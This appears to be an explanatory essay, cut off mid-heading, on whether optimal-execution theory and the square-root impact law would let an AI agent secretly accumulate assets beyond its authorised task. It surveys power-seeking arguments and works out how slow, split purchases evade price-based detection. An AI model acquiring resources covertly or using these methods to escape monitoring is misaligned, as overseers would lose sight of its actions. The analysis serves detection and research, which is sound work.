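# How far optimal trade execution could let an AI hide large-scale resource acquisition

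## The question and the market terms it needs

Optimal execution is the branch of finance that studies how to buy or sell a large amount of something at the least cost and risk. A fund that tried to buy a million shares at once would drive up the price it pays. So large investors split their orders into hundreds or thousands of small trades, spread over hours, days or weeks. Splitting keeps the cost down partly because it makes the order hard to see. Traders who notice a big buyer can buy ahead of it and sell to it at a higher price.

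An AI agent (an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction) could trade in the same way. AI safety researchers have worried for nearly two decades that capable agents might gather money, goods or computing power well beyond what their tasks require. A natural reply is that nobody can buy that much unnoticed, because heavy buying moves prices and many people watch them.

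Suppose an agent controls two billion dollars and has some way to trade. It wants to hold far more of some asset than anyone else knows, whether that asset is a company's shares, grain, land or AI chips. How much can the agent acquire before prices, other traders or official records reveal what it is doing?

### Why an AI agent might gather resources

The worry goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One of these is to acquire resources. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess robot whose only goal is to win games. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, including chess, so a powerful enough chess robot would try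 to get more of them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalized the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence. It holds that some things raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the thesis to power. It counts money, material goods, energy and computing power among the things an agent would find useful, and lists getting access to financial resources as an example of power-seeking.

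Carlsmith also pointed to an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. The agents learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place, because whoever controlled those objects tended to win. Agents can therefore learn to grab resources without being rewarded for it. But as Carlsmith noted, nobody was trying to discourage this behavior, so the experiment is poor evidence about systems whose developers are trying to prevent it.

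The main doubt is whether agents would pursue power just because it is useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that money would help him with many of his goals. He writes that it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An AI agent might have several goals too. The argument for catastrophe also requires agents to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that they would.

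The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a different objection, that something useful may not be worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take up his time and probably fail. Gallow also modelled an agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He did not find that such an agent would be more likely than not to acquire resources, but he did find that it would lean towards choices that leave more choices open later.

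Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two camps. He argues that the convergence thesis contains some truth but is of limited use for prediction, because one often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing its final goals. The thesis predicts more, he argues, about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A hidden stake in a medium-sized company would give an AI far less power than that.

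Easier concealment would weaken some of these objections more than others. Thorstad's imagined robber could already get away with it and still declines, so easier concealment would not change the behaviour of an agent with firm scruples. (Quiet buying is much milder than bank robbery, though, and often legal, so scruples might restrain it less.) Gallow's objection depends on the downsides of trying and the chance of failure, and getting caught is one way to fail. Carlsmith similarly illustrates how ease makes an attempt more likely: most people will never try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. How much an agent could buy unseen therefore bears on whether to expect it to try.

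None of this establishes that agents will hoard resources by default. Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim, and says this part of his argument is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. But someone who wants to detect such buying needs only the weaker premise that some agent might one day acquire more than its authorised task requires, because of a badly specified goal or a habit picked up in training.

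### One small order

Most stock exchanges run on an order book, which is a list of standing offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a quantity. Here is part of the book for an invented company:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | $50.03 | 800 |
| Seller | $50.02 | 500 |
| Seller | $50.01 | 300 |
| Buyer | $49.99 | 400 |
| Buyer | $49.98 | 600 |

The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, here $49.99. The ask is the lowest price any seller will take, here $50.01. The bid-ask spread is the gap between them, two cents. People usually mean the midpoint, $50.00, when they say "the price".

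Now an agent buys 200 shares immediately with a market order, which takes the best price on the list. The agent pays $50.01 a share, or $10,002, which is $2 more than the shares would cost at the midpoint price. The extra $2 buys immediate execution. A hundred shares remain on offer at $50.01, so the ask has not changed. An onlooker learns that somebody bought 200 shares, which is common throughout the day.

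The agent could instead have placed a limit order to buy at $49.99, which would have joined the list and traded only if a seller came down to that price. This saves the spread, but a seller may never come, and others can see the order while it waits in the book.

Suppose the agent had instead bought 1,000 shares at once. It would have taken all 300 at $50.01, all 500 at $50.02 and another 200 at $50.03, paying about $50.019 on average. The lowest remaining offer would then be $50.03, which would raise the midpoint by a cent. New sellers might soon offer shares at the lower prices again, or they might expect more buying and ask for higher prices.

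Whether a one-cent rise is significant depends on the stock's trading volume and volatility. Trading volume is the amount traded over some period, say a million shares a day for this company, worth about $50 million. Volatility is the typical size of price changes, say 2% a day, which here is a dollar. A one-cent rise is then a hundredth of an ordinary day's movement.

### From small orders to a metaorder

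Suppose an agent seeking a substantial holding wants 100,000 shares, a tenth of a day's volume. The single decision to buy them is a metaorder, and the small trades that carry it out are its child orders. The agent could split the metaorder into 500 child orders of 200 shares, each as unremarkable as the one above.

How conspicuous the whole looks depends on its pace, and the usual measure of pace is the participation rate, φ. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, define it as

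$$\varphi = \frac{Q}{fT}$$

where Q is the size of the metaorder, f is the volume the market trades per unit of time and T is how long the metaorder takes. If the agent buys its 100,000 shares in one day, φ is 10%. Over ten days it is 1%. The slower schedule makes the agent a smaller part of the crowd on any given day, but it leaves more time for the price to drift away for unrelated reasons, and more days on which somebody might notice a pattern.

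The metaorder's price impact is the difference between the actual price and the price there would have been without it. Bouchaud and colleagues write this as a sum. The return over some short period, x, equals the return the market would have produced without this investor, y, plus the investor's own contribution, j:

$$x_t = y_t + j_t$$

Everyone can see x, but no one can see y. If the shares close 80 cents higher on a day when the agent was buying, the agent may have caused 30 cents of the rise, or the price might have risen 80 cents anyway. Because the price ordinarily swings by a dollar a day, one day's price can't show which happened. Researchers average over many metaorders, using data that show which trades belong together, and find that average impact grows with the square root of order size. An outsider looking at one stock on one day can't take that average and doesn't know which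 trades belong together.

### Four things an observer might learn

The claim that price signals would reveal an agent's buying could mean several things, some much harder to establish than others.

An observer might learn only that the price moved. Noticing this takes no skill, but prices move constantly because of news, rumours and the trades of people with nothing to hide.

The observer might instead work out that a large buyer is active without knowing who it is. This is called order detection, and it requires recognizing that many small trades belong together. Rival traders mostly care about this kind of detection, since they can profit from a big buyer without learning its identity.

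Attribution means finding out who the buyer is, which is a separate problem from detecting the buying. Bouchaud and two colleagues at the trading firm Capital Fund Management make this distinction when they examine theories of price impact. Some theories require the market to notice that a metaorder has begun. Others require it to repeatedly and correctly match anonymous trades to whoever sent them, which the researchers call "a formidable task" that real markets probably can't manage.

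Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, records orders on a public ledger under addresses instead of names, so observers can detect a metaorder without being able to attribute it to a known trader. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (2026) compares two kinds of metaorder there. In the first, the trader submits the whole plan, and its direction, total size and duration become public as soon as the ledger records it, so observers can watch the full plan being carried out. In the second, the trader reveals no plan, and the researchers reconstruct the metaorder afterwards by joining consecutive market trades made in the same direction from the same address, with pauses of less than 30 minutes. The address is a lasting pseudonym, which the public record of trades on most stock exchanges does not provide.

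Attributing trades to an AI agent takes an extra step because AI systems are not legal persons. The legal holder listed on an account or share register will be a human or a company, and an investigator who identifies that holder still has to find out that an AI system chose the trades.

The last is recognition of purpose, which means working out why an identified buyer is buying. This matters most for monitoring power-seeking, but it is also where market data help least. An agent authorised to buy wheat isn't power-seeking when it buys the amount its job requires, but it may be if it buys three times that amount. The trades look the same in both cases, so a monitor has to know what the job was to distinguish them.

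Secrecy is weak evidence of purpose. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude AI models should behave, describes secrecy as "often (though not always)" a sign of an unfair process or an attempt to escape accountability. It also notes that normal economic life involves seeking legitimate advantage in many ways. In financial markets, legitimate secrecy is close to the norm. A pension fund and an agent hoarding resources would both hide their orders because revealing them costs money.

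These four discoveries need not come in order. A filing can reveal the buyer's name when the price has barely moved. In the Soviet grain purchases of 1972, sellers knew who their customer was but not how much it was buying from other sellers. An observer who watches only for suspicious names can therefore identify a buyer and still miss the scale of its purchases.

Evidence about one of the four is also a poor guide to the others. Measurements of price impact show how far a price moves. Statistical studies of order flow bear on detection, while data on trading venues that hide orders bear on both detection and attribution. Ownership filings and court records mostly provide names, though a court case sometimes also reveals a motive. Tests of AI agents bear on purpose, since the researchers who run a test know what they told the agent to do.

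### Capital and access

The question makes two large assumptions. One is that the agent already has capital. An agent without it would have to earn, borrow or steal the money, and each of those leaves traces, such as customers, a lender who asks questions or a victim who complains. The money might then be easier to trace than the purchases. An agent with only a few thousand dollars doesn't need clever execution because nobody notices a purchase of 200 shares, though such a small buyer also gives little reason to worry.

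The other assumption is that the agent has a legal or human channel through which it can trade. This could be a brokerage account its operator gave it for an authorised task, or a person or company that trades on its behalf, knowingly or not. Skill at trading doesn't provide such a channel. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reviewed tests of whether AI systems could set themselves up and spread without human help, and named identity checks as one of the few areas where the systems still fell short. They thought the remaining barriers might fall within a few generations of models, and some may have fallen since. But greater capability doesn't make a model a legal person, and a broker's identity check requires a legal person who is responsible for the account.

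Relaxing either assumption changes the answer. An agent with no channel could buy almost nothing on a regulated exchange, however well it split its orders. If it had several channels, an outsider would have to connect holdings under different names to see the total. If those channels ran through people, any of those people might ask what the purchases were for.

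## What theory says about splitting and hiding a large order

The standard models of optimal execution are about cost and deal with secrecy only indirectly. A separate line of theory, starting with Albert Kyle's 1985 model of insider trading, is about what the rest of the market can infer from orders.

### Why equal slices are cheapest

In 1998 the economists Dimitris Bertsimas and Andrew Lo asked how a trader who must buy a fixed number of shares by a fixed time can minimize the expected cost. *Optimal trading strategy and supply/demand dynamics* (Obizhaeva and Wang, 2013) restates their model in its simplest form. Each share the trader buys permanently raises the price by a fixed amount, γ. News also moves the price, but it is as likely to lower the price as to raise it, so it doesn't change the expected cost.

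Say the trader splits an order of Q shares into N slices of n₁, n₂ and so on. By the time of slice k, the trader's own buying has raised the price by γ(n₁ + … + n_k). Adding up what the slices cost above the starting price gives

$$\gamma\sum_{k=1}^{N} n_k\,(n_1+\dots+n_k)=\frac{\gamma}{2}\left(Q^2+\sum_{k=1}^{N} n_k^2\right)$$

The Q² term is the same for every schedule, so the trader can change only the sum of squares, which is smallest when all the slices are equal. Moving d shares from one slice of n shares to another of the same size raises the sum of their squares from 2n² to (n − d)² + (n + d)² = 2n² + 2d².

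Suppose that buying 100,000 shares raises the price by 40 cents. Buying them all at once, at the raised price, costs $40,000 more than buying them at the starting price. Splitting the order into two equal slices cuts the extra cost to $30,000, ten slices cut it to $22,000, and 500 cut it to $20,040. Splitting can't save more than half of the $40,000, because the other half depends only on how many shares the trader buys in total.

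The price also ends up 40 cents higher however the trader splits the order, but a slower purchase gives the price more time to move for other reasons. If the stock typically moves by a dollar a day and its movements are random, it typically moves by about $5 over 25 days, because random movements grow with the square root of time. Forty cents is 40% of a typical one-day movement but only 8% of a typical 25-day movement. So in this model, a slow buyer is harder to detect from the price.

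In this model, the cost approaches γQ²/2 as the slices get smaller, whether the trader takes a month or an hour, so there is no reason to wait. Obizhaeva and Wang call this economically unreasonable, and later models are attempts to fix it.

### Impact against price risk

*Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) models the cost of trading quickly by separating two kinds of price impact. Permanent impact is a change in the market's equilibrium price that lasts at least until the order is complete. Temporary impact occurs when the trader uses up the available offers faster than new ones arrive, which raises the price of the current slice of the order but not the next.

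They also counted the risk that the price drifts away before the order is complete. With one slice a day, the expected cost E and the variance of the cost, Var, are

$$E=\tfrac12\gamma Q^2+\varepsilon Q+\left(\eta-\tfrac12\gamma\right)\sum_k n_k^2,\qquad \mathrm{Var}=\sigma^2\sum_k x_k^2$$

Here ε is a fixed cost per share, such as half the bid-ask spread, η measures how steeply temporary impact rises with the number of shares bought in a day, σ is the daily volatility in dollars, and x_k is the number of shares still to buy after day k. The γ/2 is subtracted because in this version a slice's permanent impact affects only later slices. Almgren and Chriss wrote their formulas for a seller, but buying works the same way.

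A trader who cares only about expected cost again picks equal slices. One who also dislikes risk minimises E + a·Var, where a is the strength of the dislike, and the best schedule for a purchase over T days is

$$x_k = Q\,\frac{\sinh\big(\kappa(T-k)\big)}{\sinh(\kappa T)}$$

The hyperbolic sine, sinh, makes the remaining order shrink quickly at first and then more slowly. The constant κ, roughly √(aσ²/η), sets the speed. The trader trades faster when risk aversion (a) or volatility (σ) is higher, and slower when temporary impact (η) is steeper.

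Their example is an order for a million shares at $50 in a stock that trades five million shares a day and has a daily volatility of 95 cents. Buying 1% of a day's volume costs 12.5 cents a share in temporary impact, and buying 10% permanently raises the price by the same amount. Putting these values into the formulas gives the first three rows below. The last row spreads the equal slices over fifty days instead of five.

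| Schedule | Expected cost | Typical deviation | Share of volume on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on day one | $2.56 million | none | 20% |
| Risk-averse, five days | $0.91 million | $0.60 million | 9% |
| Equal slices, five days | $0.66 million | $1.04 million | 4% |
| Equal slices, fifty days | $0.24 million | $3.82 million | 0.4% |

(The first row shows no deviation only because the model treats all of the first day's trades as happening at once.)

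The risk-averse trader buys about 458,000 shares on the first day and 62,000 on the last. This trader pays $250,000 more than one who buys in equal slices, and makes up much more of the market on the first day. An agent that wanted the shares themselves and didn't mind price changes in the meantime could take the fifty-day schedule, which is the cheapest and least conspicuous of the four. The benefit of trading slowly may be an artefact of the model, though. Lillo (2021) points out that under the square-root law of impact, neither the duration of an order nor the speed of trading seems to matter.

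The impact figures in the example are rules of thumb, not measurements. Taken at face value, they imply that buying a million shares, worth $50 million, permanently raises the price by 25 cents. Even without the purchase, the stock would typically move about $2.12 over five days.

A very capable agent could improve on these schedules by forecasting prices from recent changes, but the improvement matters less as the order gets bigger. Almgren and Chriss estimated the gain when each ten-minute price change is correlated with the next. In their examples, shifting shares between slices to exploit this correlation earned between $19 and $2,571 a day, and the top figure required a very liquid stock with a correlation of 0.5. The gain doesn't grow with the size of the order, while the impact cost grows with its square. Knowing when a large seller was about to appear could be worth far more, but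 an agent can't infer that from recent prices.

Almgren and Chriss attribute price impact partly to other participants noticing the volume and adjusting their prices. But the model's impact coefficients, γ and η, are fixed, so two buyers who trade the same amounts pay the same, even if one trades in a pattern that anybody could recognise. The trader can also fix the schedule in advance, because in the model past price movements carry no information about future ones. A rival who recognised such a schedule early could work out much of the rest.

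### How the order book refills

Obizhaeva and Wang objected that temporary impact persists from one slice to the next, because new sellers take minutes or hours to arrive after a large purchase uses up the cheapest offers. Their model of the order book includes this refilling. A purchase raises the ask in proportion to its size. Part of the rise is permanent, and the rest fades at a rate ρ, which they call resilience. New sell orders arrive faster the further the ask is above its resting level.

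The best schedule is no longer a row of equal slices. The trader opens with a block of b shares, buys steadily after that, and closes with another block. The opening block pushes up the ask and so attracts sellers. The trader then buys just fast enough to keep the ask's distance from its resting level constant, which takes ρb shares a day. At the end a second block of b shares completes the order, because the trader no longer cares what happens to the price afterwards. Over T days the pieces add up to b + ρTb + b = Q, so

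$$b=\frac{Q}{\rho T+2}$$

This formula depends only on how quickly the order book refills and how much time is available, not on the book's depth or the size of the permanent impact.

Their example is an order for 100,000 shares at $100 over one day, in an order book so thin that buying everything at once would raise the ask by $20. If the book takes 135 minutes to recover halfway from a purchase, the trader should buy 25,000 shares at the start, 50,000 through the day and 25,000 at the close. This saves between 4% and 12% of the impact cost compared with buying evenly, depending on how much of the impact is permanent. If the book recovers halfway in under a minute, the opening and closing purchases shrink to about 330 shares each, and the saving is at most a third of one percent. The earlier models correspond to a book that refills instantly.

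In the slow book, the opening block instantly raises the ask by $5, which every trader watching the screen would see. The block is still optimal in the model because the only traders who react to it are sellers who offer more shares when the price rises, and they don't try to infer who is buying or whether more orders are coming. A buyer that wanted to stay hidden would have to give up some of the saving, so the cheapest schedule isn't always the hardest to detect. In a fast-refilling book, the two schedules are nearly the same.

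### Kyle's insider

The models so far take price impact as given. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) derives it from what market makers infer from order flow. The model has an insider who knows what an asset will turn out to be worth, noise traders who buy and sell at random, and market makers who set the price and take the other side of every trade. The market makers see only the total order flow and can't tell who placed which orders. Competition forces them to set the price equal to their best estimate of the asset's value, so on average they make no profit.

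In the one-period version, the value v is normally distributed around the starting price p₀ with standard deviation σv. The noise traders' net order, u, has mean zero and standard deviation σu. The insider sees v but not u and chooses an order x. The market makers then see x + u and set the price.

Suppose the market makers raise the price by λ for each share of net buying, so that p = p₀ + λ(x + u). The noise averages out, so the insider expects a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x. This is largest when

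$$x=\frac{v-p_0}{2\lambda}$$

Buying more than this would raise the price on every share by too much to be worth it.

The market makers know that the insider reasons this way. They choose λ by regression, which means dividing the covariance of the value and the order flow by the variance of the order flow. Writing β for 1/(2λ),

$$\lambda=\frac{\beta\sigma_v^2}{\beta^2\sigma_v^2+\sigma_u^2}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_v}{2\sigma_u},\qquad \beta=\frac{\sigma_u}{\sigma_v}$$

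So the price responds more to order flow when v is more uncertain and when there is less noise. In equilibrium the insider's order has the same variance as the noise, σu², so each contributes half the variance of the total flow. Observing this flow reduces the market makers' uncertainty about v from σv² to σv²/2, which means that half of the insider's private information is now in the price.

If σv is $2 and σu is 50,000 shares, the price rises by $1 for every 50,000 shares of net buying. An insider who knows the asset is worth $2 more than its price buys 50,000 shares, which raises the price by $1 on average, halfway to the true value. If the noise doubles to 100,000 shares, the price becomes half as sensitive to net buying, so the insider buys 100,000 shares and the average rise is still $1. Kyle describes the noise as camouflage. Doubling it doubles the insider's profit without revealing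 any more information.

When trading is continuous, λ is constant and equals σv/σu, twice its one-period value. The insider feeds information into the price at a steady rate, and the price reaches v by the end of the day. As the close approaches, the insider trades more aggressively on any given gap between price and value, but the gap also shrinks. These two effects cancel, so on average the insider buys at an even pace. The insider expects to earn twice as much as in the one-period version.

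The price looks like a random walk to the market makers throughout. Noise traders cause nearly all of its minute-to-minute movement, and in that sense the insider's volume is small. The insider still determines where the price ends up, because the insider keeps trading in one direction while the noise traders do not. This persistence is a natural thing to look for when trying to detect a hidden buyer.

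Later versions of Kyle's model change the pace of the insider's trading. In *Trading constraints in continuous-time Kyle models* (2022), the insider's expected orders are heaviest at the beginning and end of the period. In *Insider trading, stochastic liquidity, and equilibrium prices* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2016), the amount of noise varies over time. The insider holds back when the market is quiet and trades more aggressively when it is noisy, which is also when each share moves the price least. A monitor who treats unusually high price impact as a warning sign could therefore miss the heaviest informed buying.

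### Hiding a value and hiding a quantity

The insider in Kyle's model has private information about an asset's value and trades shares to profit from it. A buyer accumulating resources may know nothing about what the asset will be worth. Its private information is how much it holds and how much more it wants.

The cost models apply directly to an AI acquiring resources, since they assume a trader with no view about where the price is going. Kyle's point that random trading camouflages purchases also applies. The quantity anyone can buy for a given movement in price is proportional to the amount of random trading.

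Kyle's results about information do not carry over to a buyer with a quota. This buyer has no private estimate of v for the price to absorb, so the result that half of the insider's information enters the price does not apply. The buyer also keeps buying until the quota is full, even if the price reaches v, at which point Kyle's insider would have no reason to continue.

In Kyle's market, an uninformed buyer is another noise trader, and the market makers can't tell that its orders contain no news. Suppose it wants 150,000 shares in the one-period example, where σu was 50,000. The price rises by $3 on average, as if somebody had learned very good news about the asset, so the buyer overpays by $450,000. Its order is also a little over twice the typical size of the whole net order flow, so it would stand out even though the market makers can't tell orders apart.

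But a large purchase's effect on the price need not last. In the continuous version, noise trading makes the price wander and the insider's trading pulls it back towards the asset's value, v. If an uninformed buyer pushes the price too high, the insider sells. By the close the price is back at v, and the buyer has its shares. Someone who saw only the closing price would learn what the asset was worth but nothing about who had accumulated it. In this respect a large purchase is easier to hide than private information about value, because informed traders reverse its effect on the price.

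The model probably understates how much an uninformed buyer would raise the price, for two reasons. First, the market makers assume that noise is independent from one moment to the next, but a buyer filling a quota buys again and again. Market makers who knew that such buyers existed would look for runs of orders and price them differently. Second, all of these models assume that somebody is always willing to sell more at a price that rises in proportion to the order. That is a fair approximation for an order worth a fifth of a day's trading, but a poor one for a buyer that wants a fifth of all the shares in a company or most of the year's output of some chip. Such a purchase would leave less for everyone else, so the price could stay high even if everybody knew that the buyer had no inside information.

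### Rivals who notice

A rival's gain from buying ahead of a large order is easiest to calculate when each share traded moves the price permanently by γ. The rival buys m shares in small steps, the large buyer buys its Q shares, and the rival then sells its m shares. The rival gains γmQ, which is exactly the extra amount the large buyer pays.

With the figures that Almgren and Chriss used, a rival who bought 200,000 shares ahead of the million-share order would gain $50,000 in this way. But buying those shares in a day would cost over $100,000 in spread and temporary impact, so the rival would lose money even before the cost of selling. To profit, the rival would need either a market where permanent impact is large compared with the cost of buying and selling, or enough warning to buy slowly.

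Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen developed the theory of such predatory trading in 2005. But in a 2009 model by Torsten Schöneborn and Alexander Schied, which *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* summarises, traders who learn of a large order may either prey on it or supply liquidity to it, depending on how liquid the market is and how many of these traders there are. Whether the large trader announces or hides the order depends on the same two factors.

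Predators of this kind need to know about the order beforehand. Back-runners, which Liyan Yang and Haoxiang Zhu modelled in 2020, learn about it from the part that has already traded. Kyle's insider would be badly exposed to them because the size of its order is proportional to the gap between value and price. A rival who could see one order exactly could calculate the value, v, and would then know everything the insider knows.

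A resource gatherer's orders reveal less than an informed trader's. One purchase of 200 shares contains no news about their value, so a back-runner can profit only from the buying still to come. If it overestimates that buying, it may be left holding shares after the large buyer has finished. The total is therefore the most damaging thing an uninformed buyer can reveal. Traders who don't know the total may still be unable to trade against the buyer with much confidence, even if they know who it is.

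### Why announcing can be cheaper

Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer showed in 1991 why a buyer might announce an order in advance (a practice known as sunshine trading), even though rivals can exploit the information. Kyle's market makers raise the price because an order might come from someone with private information. If a buyer could convince them that its order contained no information, they would subtract it from the order flow before inferring anything from the rest. Since they don't mind risk, they would fill the order without raising the price.

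Real dealers are averse to risk and have limited capital, but announcing an order can still help. In a second version of the model, potential sellers must pay a fixed cost to take part in the market, and they learn from an announcement when taking part will be worthwhile. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* notes that this effect can reverse when that cost is low. It also found that announced orders on Hyperliquid moved prices less than comparable hidden ones, though traders chose which kind to place.

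An insider would also like to pass for uninformed, so other traders need a reason to believe the announcement. Admati and Pfleiderer argue that announcing commits a trader to a slow and public execution, which is costly for someone whose information will soon be stale. A resource gatherer with no such information would not face that cost, so on price alone it ought to announce. If it hides instead, it may be paying extra for secrecy, though innocent buyers who fear predatory traders may do the same.

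Announcements also affect buyers who stay silent, because the orders that uninformed traders announce no longer camouflage everyone else's. In Kyle's formula σu falls and λ rises, so if half the noise disappears, each remaining hidden share moves the price twice as far. Admati and Pfleiderer likewise found, in the version of their model with private information, that announcing raises costs for traders who don't announce. Hiding a large order would therefore cost more in a market where most large, innocent buyers announced theirs.

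## Measured price impact of large orders

The models in the last section make impact proportional to size, so that twice the shares move the price twice as far. Real prices respond less steeply. Since the 1980s, researchers and trading firms have found that the average impact of a metaorder is roughly

$$I \approx Y\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

where Q is the size of the order, V the daily volume, σ the daily volatility and Y a constant near one. This is the square-root law. Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, lists reports of it from shares, futures, currencies, options and Bitcoin.

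The invented company trades a million shares a day at $50, with a volatility of 2%. If Y is 1, an order for 10,000 shares, or 1% of a day's volume, moves the price 0.2% on average, or 10 cents. An order for 100,000 shares moves it about 0.63%, or 32 cents, and an order for a full day's volume would move it 2%. The first 50,000 shares of the 100,000-share order account for about 22 of the 32 cents, and the last 50,000 account for the rest.

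### Tests in Tokyo and on Apple shares

Many tests of the law use one fund's private records, and that fund may not be typical. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) instead used every order sent to the Tokyo Stock Exchange between January 2012 and November 2019, with codes that let them follow individual traders. They counted a trader's consecutive market orders in the same direction as one metaorder, and fitted impact to Q^δ for each stock with more than 100,000 metaorders. Because the exchange reassigned the codes in 2015, Sato and Kanazawa treated each stock as a new one after that date, for a total of 2,299 fits.

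The exponent δ averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. The same fits on simulated prices that obeyed an exact square-root law also averaged 0.489, with almost as much scatter. Most of the scatter was therefore chance, and the method slightly underestimates δ, so the corrected average is 0.500. Separate fits for 1,293 active traders gave an average δ of 0.493. Those traders presumably used very different strategies, so it is doubtful that an AI agent could escape the law just by trading in an unusual style. The average Y across stocks was 0.84.

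Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The “double” square-root law*, used data from the same exchange to look inside metaorders in 100 heavily traded stocks and funds. They found that a single child order of size q already has an impact proportional to √q, once the market has had time to absorb it, and that this impact then fades with the inverse square root of time. The two effects together produce the law for the whole order. If N child orders of size q arrive at regular intervals, their remaining impacts add up to roughly

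$$\sqrt{q}\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}+\dots+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)\approx 2\sqrt{qN}=2\sqrt{Q}$$

They also shuffled the traders' codes at random, so that each new "metaorder" was a string of trades by unrelated people. These fake metaorders had the same square-root impact as the real ones, which suggests that the size of the price response is a poor way to recognise a single planned purchase.

Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested the law without trader codes, using 178 trading days of data on Apple shares from December 2024 to August 2025. Vasaikar split each day into 30-second periods, labelled each by whether buying or selling dominated, and joined consecutive periods with the same label. This produced 1,012 reconstructed metaorders from the first 20 days. The best-fitting exponent was 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.66, which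 rules out impact proportional to size. Y was 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for other people's trades that the method includes in each metaorder.

The Apple result is much weaker evidence than the Tokyo results because it covers one stock and its curve is fitted to the averages of only four size groups. The need for the correction also shows that a reconstructed metaorder may mix several buyers, so the study doesn't show that anyone could identify a particular buyer in the anonymous record.

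### Patience does not reduce the average impact

As Lillo noted, an order's speed doesn't seem to affect its impact under the square-root law. Bouchaud and colleagues give an example in which two orders of the same size have essentially the same impact, though one makes up 0.1% of trading while it runs and the other 1%. *Impact is not just volatility* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2019) checked this by sorting the orders of US institutional investors by duration. For all but the smallest orders, the impact curves for short and long orders coincided.

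Almgren and Chriss assumed the opposite, which is why their fifty-day schedule for a million shares cost less than a tenth as much as buying them all in one day. With their volatility of 95 cents and their daily volume of five million shares, the square-root law gives a final impact of 42 cents at any speed. If impact builds up along a square-root curve, the average share costs two-thirds of that above the starting price, so the order's impact cost is about $280,000 whether it takes a day or ten weeks. (This stretches the law, since the order is a fifth of a day's volume and few measured orders last longer than a few days.)

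Some evidence points the other way. In *Market impacts and the life cycle of investors orders* (2014), orders of similar size had a stronger and more linear impact when they were executed faster. *Market Impact* (2018) calls the role of duration "a controversial matter". Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Over a window of T days volatility grows to σ√T and volume to VT, and if both go into the formula, T cancels:

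$$\sigma\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\frac{Q}{VT}}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

If a researcher measures volume over the order's own window but uses daily volatility, the resulting formula depends on how fast the order is executed, unlike the other version.

Very small orders are an exception to the square-root law. *Crossover from Linear to Square-Root Market Impact* (2018) reports that impact becomes proportional to size below about 0.1% of daily volume. At these sizes a slower order moves the price less, so the law probably overstates the impact of an extremely patient buyer.

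### A tenth of one standard deviation

As in the earlier models, a slower purchase is still harder to see against the price's ordinary wandering. A participant with a share φ of all trading buys Q = φVT shares in T days. Putting this into the square-root law and dividing by the price's ordinary random movement over the same window gives

$$\frac{Y\sigma\sqrt{\varphi T}}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}=Y\sqrt{\varphi}$$

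With Y = 1, a buyer who makes up 1% of trading shifts the price by a tenth of one standard deviation of the noise over the same period, however long the buying lasts. Under the square-root law, the shift and the noise both grow with √T, so a year of steady buying is no easier to see in a price chart than a week of it. If impact were permanent and proportional to size, as in the simplest models of the last section, the shift would grow with T instead, and a steady buyer would become more obvious every month.

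An observer could still detect the shift by averaging over many windows. The standard error of an average over n windows is 1/√n standard deviations, so a shift of 0.1 standard deviations is two standard errors above zero when n is 400. In general, reaching two standard errors takes 4/(Y²φ) windows.

| Share of trading | Shift if Y = 1 | Windows needed | Shift if Y = 0.5 | Windows needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
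| 0.1% | 0.03 | 4,000 | 0.016 | 16,000 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 400 | 0.05 | 1,600 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 40 | 0.16 | 160 |

These numbers set a lenient standard for detection. With 400 windows, an observer who requires two standard errors would miss a real 1% buyer about half the time, and would need nearly 800 windows to detect it 80% of the time. An observer with only closing prices needs even more, because part of the impact has faded by the close. Bouchaud and colleagues put Y at about 0.32 for end-of-day prices, which raises the 400 windows to about 3,900.

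The observer must also know when each window began and ended and whether the participant was buying or selling, and someone who knows all this has already found the buyer by other means. If each purchase takes ten trading days, 400 purchases in one stock would take about 16 years. A buyer active in hundreds of stocks at once would produce windows much faster, and subtracting the whole market's movement would remove some of the noise.

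Trading records are consistent with the arithmetic. Bucci and colleagues calculated that an asset manager whose trades make up 1% of volume shifts the price by about 5% of its volatility, so those trades account for only 0.25% of the variance in price changes. The 5% figure corresponds to Y = 0.5.

### Is it only random movement?

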